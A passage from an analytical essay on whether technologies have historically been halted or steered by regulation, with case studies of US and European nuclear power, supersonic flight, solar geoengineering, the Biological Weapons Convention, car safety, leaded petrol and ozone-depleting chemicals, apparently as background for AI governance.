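| Hard to tell apart | High | Both | 1 of 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no provisions for verification.

Anti-satellite weapons show how hard it is to limit a weapon that resembles civilian technology. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits. Soviet negotiators often asked to include the American space shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too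 much about other American systems. Yet the same two governments did limit long-range missiles. An attempt in 1964 had failed, when civilian and military rockets still shared boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s only the missiles were kept in underground silos, so each side could tell them apart from space rockets at a distance.

The pattern is striking, but weaker than it looks in the table. Vaynman and Volpe themselves classified the technologies, and some of the sixteen successes in the third row share a treaty. Three others are restrictions that victors imposed on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe also count motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, although they mention no attempt to negotiate over them.

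A complete halt would avoid the detection problem. If nobody may build a spacecraft that can dock with another, every such craft is a violation, and inspectors do not have to work out what it is for. But that ban would also have grounded the space shuttle. Easier verification is therefore an advantage only if states will give up the civilian uses too, and they will be less willing to do so the more widely they use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. However, their theory concerns treaties between rivals, and a government that inspects its own companies has much less to fear from what the inspectors see.

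Some agreements have also successfully limited a technology without banning it. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because warships are large and look different from merchant ships. This fits Schelling's argument, since he insisted on all-or-nothing terms mainly for agreements that people reach tacitly or through haphazard negotiation, and countries can agree on a number when they can talk to each other and count each other's ships.

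### Why a mild rule can hold where a ban fails

A ban takes away all the profit from a technology, so it gives people more reason to cheat than a rule that takes away only part of it. Suppose a product earns its maker 100 a year, and a rule requiring a cleaner process would cost the maker 10. If a cheat has a one in five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed 500 to deter breaking the ban, but only 50 to deter breaking the rule. This stronger incentive to cheat was one of von Neumann's reasons for expecting prohibition to fail.

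A mild rule also divides the opposition. Firms that can comply cheaply have little reason to fight it, and some may gain from it, as makers of ozone-depleting chemicals could if they had substitutes to sell. A total ban gives every firm in the industry the same reason to resist. But violations of a ban are often easier to detect. Anyone who finds a banned product on sale knows that somebody has broken the law, while checking whether a factory used the cleaner process a rule requires may take laboratory tests.

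### Who holds the default

Suppose that five bodies must each approve a technology, and that each independently does so with probability 0.7. The chance that all five approve is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At least one therefore blocks the technology about 83 per cent of the time, even though each is more likely to approve it than not.

Now suppose that nobody needs permission, and that a halt requires all five producers to abstain. If each abstains with probability 0.7, again independently, the halt holds only 17 per cent of the time. A mild rule that each producer obeys with probability 0.9 holds 59 per cent of the time. People are equally cautious in both cases, but the default differs. In the first case, the technology is kept out unless everyone agrees to allow it, which makes halting easier. In the second, it goes ahead unless everyone agrees to keep it out, which makes mild steering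 easier.

Independence is a strong assumption, because regulators read the same reports and producers watch one another. If all five in each group always made the same choice, the bodies would block the technology 30 per cent of the time and the producers' halt would hold 70 per cent of the time, which reverses the result. Real cases presumably fall between full independence and identical choices.

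The example also counts a rule as a failure if even one producer breaks it. That standard is too strict when harm grows with output, because a pollution rule that four out of five factories obey still prevents most of the pollution. AI Impacts notes that the risks of past technologies have mostly grown with output, but that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a rule that four out of five AI producers obey would not be enough.

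A step that any one person can take alone is hard to prevent, even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some far-reaching step alone. If they all act on their own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is optimal, because only one person needs to underestimate the harm. The paper recommends that people in this position defer more to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the history of unilateral action does not support this advice, and quotes Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conceding as much. This objection is about whether such steps usually turn out badly, so it does not affect the point that they are hard to prevent.

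The same technology can be blocked by default within a country but allowed by default internationally. Within a country, a company may need licences from several agencies, any of which can stop it. Internationally, no licence is usually needed, so a worldwide halt lasts only as long as every capable country abstains. We should therefore expect national halts to be fairly common and global ones rare, and an international standard that is easy to meet to spread further than an international ban. Hanson concedes that regional blocks have been common, which fits this expectation.

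The default can also change as a technology spreads. Before anyone uses it, a veto keeps it out. Once it is legal and popular, a ban needs everyone's approval, so a veto protects the technology. If five bodies must all approve a ban and each would independently back it with probability 0.7, it passes 17 per cent of the time. A law to steer the technology needs the same five approvals, but if it is mild enough for each body to back it with probability 0.9, it passes 59 per cent of the time.

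### Is it easier to prevent innovation than proliferation?

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger claims that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, the spread of a technology that already exists. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters are hard to build and maintain. If regulation crushes one, the work typically does not move to another country, because places that flout international rules seldom have the capital, educated workers and rule of law it needs. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. In the toy example, a cluster reduces the number of producers who have to abstain. The halt would hold 70 per cent of the time with one producer, compared with 17 per cent with five.

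Nuclear weapons support only part of the claim, and Heninger himself calls them mixed evidence. By his count, about ten countries have them but only the United States and France developed them independently, so copying seems to have been easier than inventing. He also notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea have reached roughly the level of the superpowers in the 1940s and 1950s, and that the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961. He thinks test bans probably helped stop bombs from getting bigger, although armies may also have had little use for bigger ones. But nobody prevented their invention, while efforts to prevent proliferation have been fairly successful, since far more than ten countries could have built a bomb. One reason, according to Vaynman and Volpe, is that nuclear technology has few uses, so countries could let inspectors into their reactors without revealing much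 about the rest of their armed forces.

Biological weapons are more direct evidence against the claim. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning their development but kept developing them. It had its own laboratories and a habit of secrecy, so it did not need a commercial cluster or a good reputation abroad. Heninger's argument is about places that attract innovators, and it is much weaker for governments that can order scientists to do the work.

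Covid vaccines partly support Heninger's argument. Russia and China relaxed their testing rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the best medical research still being in the West. Looser rules evidently did not produce a leading research industry within a year or two. But the West made better vaccines under stricter rules, so the case is poor evidence that regulation stops innovation.

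The claim is also hard to test, because we can see many failures to prevent innovation but have no record of inventions that never happened. Heninger suggests that the break-up of the American telephone monopoly in the 1980s, which scattered the researchers at its prolific Bell Labs, may have prevented some technologies. That is plausible, but nobody can name them.

Heninger's claim compares an early stage with a late one. Even if he is right, steering may also be easier early on. AI Impacts thinks scientists have unusually large influence over a technology while it is new. If they can persuade their colleagues to give up a dangerous line of work, they may also be able to persuade them to pursue a safer version of it.

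## Which technologies have been halted, and what ended the halt?

Halts should be easier to find within countries than across them, because a country usually has someone who can block a technology and the world does not. The record mostly fits this. Several Western countries stopped building nuclear plants, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its land, while other countries continued or were free to. Solar geoengineering and biological weapons come closer to having been halted worldwide, but nobody has been ready to deploy geoengineering on a large scale, and the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons in secret.

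### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States went about 35 years without starting construction on a new nuclear plant, though no law stopped it. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry account, records no construction starts between 1977 and 2013, while AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) dates the last start to 1978. Utilities cancelled more than 120 orders. But plants already under construction kept opening, including 87 from 1973 to 1987, and nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity.

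AI Impacts traces it to local protests, which got a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California cancelled in 1964 and then grew into national organisations. These organisations never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, often while plants were half built. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists planned this or the regulator just had no reason to care about cost.

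Nuclear plants became slower and more expensive to build. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, and that by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. The cost rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000, adjusted for inflation. Pielke takes these costs from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in several countries.

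These figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest on the money borrowed during construction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, called this an error and accused the earlier paper of cherry-picking its data. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that their critics had confused several different measures of cost. The point about interest is a good one, because much of the cost of delay comes from interest. If a builder borrows at 7 per cent a year and spends the money evenly, interest adds about 19 per cent to the bill when construction takes five years and about 67 per cent when it takes fourteen. Including interest therefore makes the rise in costs steeper for American plants.

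It is harder to say how much of the rise the regulator caused. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that mostly blames regulation, cites a study of plants built between 1976 and 1988 that attributed 72 per cent of the increase to indirect costs such as engineers and managers. But MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, which describes the same research, reports that changes in safety rules could explain only some of the excess. It also reports that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. If so, builders failed to learn from experience even when they had plenty of it, and the halt cannot be the only reason that nuclear power stayed expensive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) offers some support for the political explanation, finding that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with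 more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not.

Utilities also needed fewer plants than they had expected. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* puts actual consumption at the equivalent of 500. Protesters and regulators raised the price of nuclear power just as its market was shrinking, so their role in the halt is probably overstated.

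AI Impacts estimates that each year the halt costs the United States tens of billions of dollars and causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths. The upper figures are based on nuclear plants replacing coal plants generating a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. This would save $16 billion a year at $20 per megawatt-hour, and prevent 20,000 deaths a year at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power.

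Both results depend on generous assumptions. AI Impacts' saving comes partly from assuming that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter of their own. AI Impacts also says that coal's share of electricity had fallen to 20 per cent by 2022, so its scenario would mean replacing every coal plant in the country. If nuclear power replaced gas instead, the estimate would drop to 2,000 lives and almost no direct saving. Scientific American cites a National Research Council study of the opposite change, in which coal plants replaced the 104 reactors then running. Those reactors also supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. The study estimated that the change would cause thousands of extra deaths, so AI Impacts' lower figure seems safer to rely on than its upper one.

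The halt began to weaken in 2013, when work started on two reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the South Carolina utilities abandoned their reactors in 2017, after spending billions of dollars. The estimated cost of the Georgia reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only because the federal government promised financial support.

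Policy has since moved further towards building reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 includes measures to encourage nuclear exports, according to *Nuclear Energy*, a briefing for Congress (Holt, 2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, whereas its reviews of applications filed since 2006 had averaged six years. Owners are also restarting closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Faster growth in electricity demand is helping to end a halt that slow growth helped to cause. But a restart uses a plant paid for long ago, so it is weak evidence that Americans can again build one at a price buyers will accept.

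### Germany and Italy

Germany and Italy went further and closed reactors that were already running, each after a nuclear accident abroad. They did so even though entrenchment should make closing reactors much harder than refusing to build new ones. Italy took about four years to finish and Germany took twelve.

German builders started no new reactors after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens later decided on a slow phase-out, and Angela Merkel's government reversed it. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, her government shut almost half of the country's plants at once and ordered the rest to close by 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

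Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the social cost at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of that came from about 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution. AI Impacts repeats this death toll. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

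Italy acted sooner. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and by 1990 all four of the country's plants had shut. A government elected in 2008 wanted to build new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, after Fukushima. That government had called the closures a mistake costing more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this into €1.8 billion a year, though spreading it over the 21 years from 1987 to 2008 gives about €2.4 billion a year. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from politicians who were campaigning for reactors.

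Nuclear power is reviving, but unevenly. In 2025, Italy's government tried again with a bill to permit new reactors, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law, but Taiwan closed its last working reactor.

### Did Chernobyl argue for safer reactors or for none?

AI Impacts argues that Chernobyl made a strong case for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a case for abolishing nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues blame the accident on negligent operators and critical flaws in the RBMK, a Soviet type of reactor. Italian voters were among those who took it as a case against nuclear power in general. In Sweden, where the fallout landed unevenly, Mehic (2023) found in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* that voters in the places that received more of it became more opposed to nuclear power and more likely to support the Greens.

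Elsewhere, people responded to the Chernobyl accident by fixing the reactors rather than abandoning nuclear power. Engineers studied and upgraded every RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Ukraine itself kept its nuclear industry. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* explains that the mass protests of 1989 owed much to anti-Soviet feeling, and that after independence the country desperately needed the electricity.

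Nuclear construction had begun to decline before Chernobyl, which also gets blamed for the decline. American builders started their last plant of that era eight or nine years before the accident, although Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) claims that the accident ended nuclear construction in the United States. According to Scientific American, about 20 new reactors a year came online worldwide in the 15 years before the accident, but only four a year by 1991. But reactors take so long to build that many were missing in 1991 because nobody had started them in the early 1980s, before the accident.

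The Chernobyl accident probably did stop or delay some plants already under construction. In Makarin and colleagues' data, growth in the number of plants dropped immediately and permanently after 1986, mainly in democracies. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023) attributes the drop to longer construction delays there. Frightened voters may not have been the only cause. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more to political campaigns after the accident, and the members of Congress who received the money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against it. These are correlations, but they suggest that nuclear power's competitors took advantage of the public's fear.

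Opponents of nuclear power wanted to abolish it, but the industry ended up smaller instead. Democracies built fewer new plants and, to meet demand, kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues find that such reactors have more accidents, so building fewer plants did not make the industry safer.

AI Impacts' claim also assumes that a safer reactor was available. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* recounts that civilian builders adopted the light-water reactor because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines in the 1950s. Large versions need constant cooling even when switched off. By the time the public had seen what could go wrong, utilities had settled on this design and largely abandoned the alternatives, so people who distrusted it could vote against nuclear power but had no way to choose a different reactor.

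### Supersonic flight over the United States

In 1973 a single Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. In 1964 the government had flown military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months to test whether people would get used to sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde had flown before the ban but did not carry paying passengers until 1976, so the ban fell between development and first deployment.

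Although people had complained about noise, the FAA limited speed, which made the rule easy to check. Airlines obeyed it. When the American airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it kept the aircraft below the speed of sound. But a manufacturer who worked out how to soften the boom gained nothing, because the rule also banned quiet supersonic airliners.

How much the ban held back supersonic travel is very uncertain. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, yet only British Airways and Air France kept it in regular service, with seven aircraft each, until 2003. It burned a great deal of fuel, and oil prices rose sharply in the year of the ban, so the first generation of supersonic airliners would probably have struggled even without the ban. The larger loss may be the second generation, which nobody built. Without overland routes the market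 was small, and manufacturers had little chance to find out whether they could make a cheaper aircraft.

After half a century, both engineers and politicians were challenging the ban on supersonic flight. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and said that in the right conditions the boom never reached the ground. NASA's X-59, built to replace the boom with a soft thump, first flew that October. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to regulate noise instead. Only the FAA could repeal the rule, through rulemaking, and the order gave it until June 2027 to finish a permanent noise standard. Such a standard turns a halt into steering, because airlines may fly at any speed if their aircraft are quiet enough.

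### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Scientists and campaigners have stalled the technology at the research stage. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes a taboo on even publishing about the idea, which the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke in 2006. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009.

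Outdoor experiments have fared worse. AI Impacts counts two serious attempts since 2010 to test stratospheric spraying, and neither went ahead. In 2012, a British team dropped its plan to spray water from a balloon. Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a test of spraying sea salt to brighten clouds.

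All of these tests were far too small to affect the climate, and opponents mostly feared what would follow. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports their worry that experiments would lead to billionaires or single countries deploying the technology without anyone else's consent, and would distract from cutting emissions. AI Impacts points out that the opponents' argument is circular. They say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that is partly because they have blocked the research.

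AI Impacts estimates in its table *Incentivized technologies not pursued* that solar geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century, at a direct cost of only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. That cost agrees with Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner's 2018 engineering estimate of a little over $2 billion. But no single country could collect the whole benefit. In its longer study, AI Impacts puts the net gain to one large country at around $10 billion a year, a hundredth to a thousandth of the global figure. That country would also have to answer for any harm, and Skeptical Science lists disrupted rainfall and possible damage to the ozone layer among the risks. Governments have therefore had much less incentive to use the technology than the table implies. They also could not yet have used it, because Smith and Wagner found that no existing aircraft was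 suitable.

Legal restrictions on geoengineering are growing, but the halt is weakening in practice. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025, and scientific advisers to the European Union have recommended a moratorium on deployment. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work. Yet in the same year a private company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million to develop particles and the means to spray them, and a British government agency agreed to pay for small outdoor experiments. Opponents had relied on public funders to reject such projects, but private investors do not have to follow those funders' advice.

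### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. Nearly every country has joined the convention, giving it the widest reach of any halt considered here, and it applies to a technology that several armies had already developed. Its first supporters gave up very little by backing it. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

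The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officials presented as civilian and that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The deception lasted until scientists defected and the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

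The convention did nothing to expose any of this, because it contains no inspections. Negotiators spent years trying to add them, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. No country openly has a biological weapons programme today, as AI Impacts notes, but the US government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having secret ones. The treaty seems to have restrained states that saw little use for the weapons or would have been ashamed to be caught with them, but it did not stop the state that wanted them most, and for two decades the other members could not prove that state was breaking the treaty.

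### Four shorter cases

| Technology | Who stopped it, and where | Stage | How long | What they gave up | What weakened the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human challenge trials | Ethics boards and regulators, mainly in rich countries | Established but rare practice | Since the 1970s, never completely | Faster vaccines | At least 60 trials took place between 1970 and 2018 |
| Heritable human gene editing | Scientists and legislators in many countries | Research, before medical use | About a decade since it became practical | Perhaps the prevention of some inherited diseases | A Chinese researcher edited embryos that became babies in 2018, and was jailed |
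| Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes | Governments, including those of Sweden, South Africa and Libya | Mostly development, though South Africa had six bombs | Decades, and still holding | A nuclear deterrent | Little so far in these three countries |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | The shogunate | Wide use | About 250 years | Better weapons, with few wars to use them in | Western warships, from 1853 |

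The largest figure for any of these cases is AI Impacts' estimate that not running challenge trials for covid vaccines led to 100,000 to a million deaths. Such estimates are rough, as a separate AI Impacts essay puts the number at only "many thousands".

The nuclear programmes are better evidence that governments can give up something they badly want, though many did so under pressure from an ally or in return for its protection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. On that view, other countries' restraint depended partly on the interests of the two superpowers, which had shown no restraint themselves.

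Japan controlled its firearms for a long time but did not abolish them. In 1979 the American writer Noel Perrin popularised the story that the country, which had some of the world's largest stocks of guns, deliberately went back to the sword. This would be the most impressive case of all if it were true, but historians have since raised serious doubts. The shogunate licensed gunsmiths and restricted their output, but feudal lords kept their arsenals, and farmers used guns in large numbers to scare off animals. Demand for military guns also fell because the civil wars had ended.

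### Did blocking go badly for those who did it?

Hanson thinks all this caution has been a mistake. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he claims that blocking big changes has on average gone "quite badly" for the regions that did it, and he treats this as the main reason to be wary of doing it again. He lists no cases. When a reader asked which changes he meant, the answer in the comments was nuclear energy.

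He has a point about nuclear energy, at least in Germany, where a thousand extra deaths a year is a serious harm. But a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion is at most about 0.2 per cent of the German economy, and would be hard to spot in a comparison of Germany with its neighbours. AI Impacts thinks American growth was probably somewhat slower without cheap nuclear power, but notes that other industries kept the economy growing. The United States lost almost nothing by giving up biological weapons, and without supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles, Americans could still take slower planes. Challenge trials may have been an exception, where the halt led to large losses.

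These cases therefore support a weaker claim than Hanson's, that blocking a useful technology usually causes some loss. He may have larger changes in mind. AI Impacts mentions the Ming dynasty's fifteenth-century decision to stop sending out its great fleets, which it thinks may have affected China's development for centuries. One disaster on that scale could outweigh many small losses, and Hanson would then be right about the average loss. But China's later troubles had many causes, and one would need to show that ending the voyages was an important one.

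Another commenter on Overcoming Bias objects that regional cases are poor evidence about a worldwide halt. A region that blocks a technology alone can fall behind its rivals, but a worldwide halt would leave no rivals ahead. That suggests Hanson's record overstates the harm a worldwide halt would do. On the other hand, a region acting alone can still buy what others make, as Germany did when it imported electricity, and can adopt the technology later once others have improved it, and neither would be possible in a worldwide halt.

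Regional comparisons can also mislead because a halt in one place slows progress in others. AI Impacts points out that China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in the 1960s, and that another advanced Chinese reactor follows a German design that started up in 1967. China kept building while the West stopped, but it had fewer new Western ideas to build on, so comparing the two understates how much the Western halt slowed progress. No regional comparison is possible for solar geoengineering because no country has deployed it, and every estimate of what the world is missing comes from a model.

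## Which technologies have been steered after they spread?

Most of the halts above came before many people relied on the technology. Governments tried to change cars, petrol, refrigerants and social media when hundreds of millions of people already used them, and that entrenchment should have made the attempts fail. Solar power, by contrast, was new, and governments subsidised it to steer an electricity system that ran mainly on fossil fuels.

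### Car safety in the United States

*Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* mentions two physicians, Claire Straith and C.J. Strickland, who were calling for seat belts and padded dashboards in cars in the 1930s. Carmakers didn't think safety would be profitable. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with extra safety features, but it sold badly, and the industry stopped mentioning safety.

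For decades, officials tried to improve roads and drivers but not vehicles. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued that drivers will always make mistakes and that cars should protect them when they do. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* sold steadily but unspectacularly until the public learned that General Motors had hired private detectives to look for ways to discredit him. The company's president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing. Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards with no votes against it, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966, about thirty years after the doctors' warnings. The first standards took effect in 1968.

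US traffic deaths fell from 5.50 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.19 in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). NHTSA, which now sets vehicle safety standards, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), lower than in any year except 2014. Annual deaths fell from 50,894 in 1966 to 39,254 in 2024, even though Americans drove more than three and a half times as far.

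It is much less clear how much of this the law caused. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a review by the CDC, the American public health agency, presents the long decline in the death rate as a public health success. Richter, Barach and colleagues, in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes*, call it a failure, partly because most of the decline came before 1966. That is true in absolute terms, since the rate dropped by 18.6 points between 1921 and 1966 and by 4.3 points between 1966 and 2024. But the proportional falls were almost the same, at 77 per cent in the first period and 78 per cent in the second. Driving was clearly getting safer without federal standards, although the improvement had stalled by the time Congress acted, with the rate rising from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966.

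A more direct approach is to estimate what each safety device does in a crash. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane, who used to work for NHTSA, does this for belts, airbags, stronger doors, collapsible steering columns and other equipment. He calculates that they saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Without this equipment, the death rate that year would have been 2.07 instead of 1.14. Safety equipment therefore nearly halved the rate, but the rate would have fallen by 62 per cent since 1966 even without it. Likely reasons include better roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) cites a federal study that attributes a larger share, half of the improvement since 1960, to vehicle technology.

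The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that the standards had saved no lives on balance, because drivers who feel safer take more risks and kill more pedestrians. If so, Kahane's method would overstate the benefit, because it measures how well people survive crashes and could miss any extra crashes that the equipment encourages. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several researchers who had found that the standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers offset some of the benefit by taking more risks, but that the direct effect of the equipment was much larger. That seems the most reasonable reading, and it implies that the law saved lives, but fewer than the raw death rates suggest.

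Seat belts accounted for more of the lives saved than anything else, 15,485 in 2012. But for years most Americans didn't wear them. A federal rule led carmakers to fit their 1974 models with a device that kept the engine from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Its supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned it within months. Ten years later New York became the first state to require people to wear belts, and others followed. The public came to accept these laws, though they enforced belt use less reliably than the device had. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, the fastest increase in Kahane's series.

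Carmakers challenged NHTSA's rules in court. The agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules that were decided between 1968 and 1978, according to the law scholars Mashaw and Harfst in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. Judges wanted real-world proof that a technology was practical, which is hard to supply before anyone has had to build it. The agency then largely gave up writing ambitious rules and turned to recalling defective cars, although vehicle failure causes only about 2 per cent of crashes. When it resumed rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that much of this equipment would have spread anyway, so the later rules do badly on the third test of steering. The early rules do better on that test because carmakers had shown for thirty years that they would not act voluntarily.

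### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, because tetraethyl lead made engines run better. In 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died after suffering convulsions, and dozens more went to hospital. Some American cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales. But in 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting it, and sales resumed.

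Collingridge's information problem explains only part of what followed. People knew within two years that concentrated lead could kill the workers who handled it, but not whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes harmed everyone else. For decades, the experts best placed to find out worked with the industry. By the 1970s, almost all the petrol in the world contained lead.

The United States issued its first national limits on lead in petrol in 1973, 49 years after the refinery deaths, partly because carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel regardless of concerns about lead poisoning. Old cars could keep using leaded petrol until their owners scrapped them. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food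 cans at the time, but petrol was the main source.

Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped launch a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that local oil dealers and lead producers resisted the change, and that refineries needed investment. Campaigners tested blood in Ghana to show how much lead people had absorbed, and all of sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006. Fuels and Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* says that the Asia-Pacific region followed by 2007, except for North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan, which did not switch until about 2016. Algeria was last. Its government had intended to let the state oil company sell leaded petrol until the end of 2021, but stocks ran out in July.

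UNEP credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion every year. That saving is about 2.5 per cent of world economic output in 2021, a great deal to attribute to one fuel additive. UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* attributes the estimate to a study that UNEP commissioned, and UNEP was celebrating its own campaign. The drop in blood lead levels is firmer evidence that the policy worked.

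Whether leaded petrol was halted or steered depends on what one counts as the technology. Tetraethyl lead was halted as an additive for road fuel almost as completely as anything in the historical record, though small aircraft with piston engines still burn it. For drivers, the change was a case of steering, because they kept their cars, filled them at the same pumps and mostly noticed no difference.

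### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once seemed to be ideal industrial chemicals. They don't burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. They based this warning on theory and some laboratory chemistry, since nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

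Governments nevertheless acted faster than they had on cars or lead. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, four years after the warning. CFCs were easy to replace in aerosols, because a deodorant can work with a different propellant or a pump, but their use in refrigeration and foam kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

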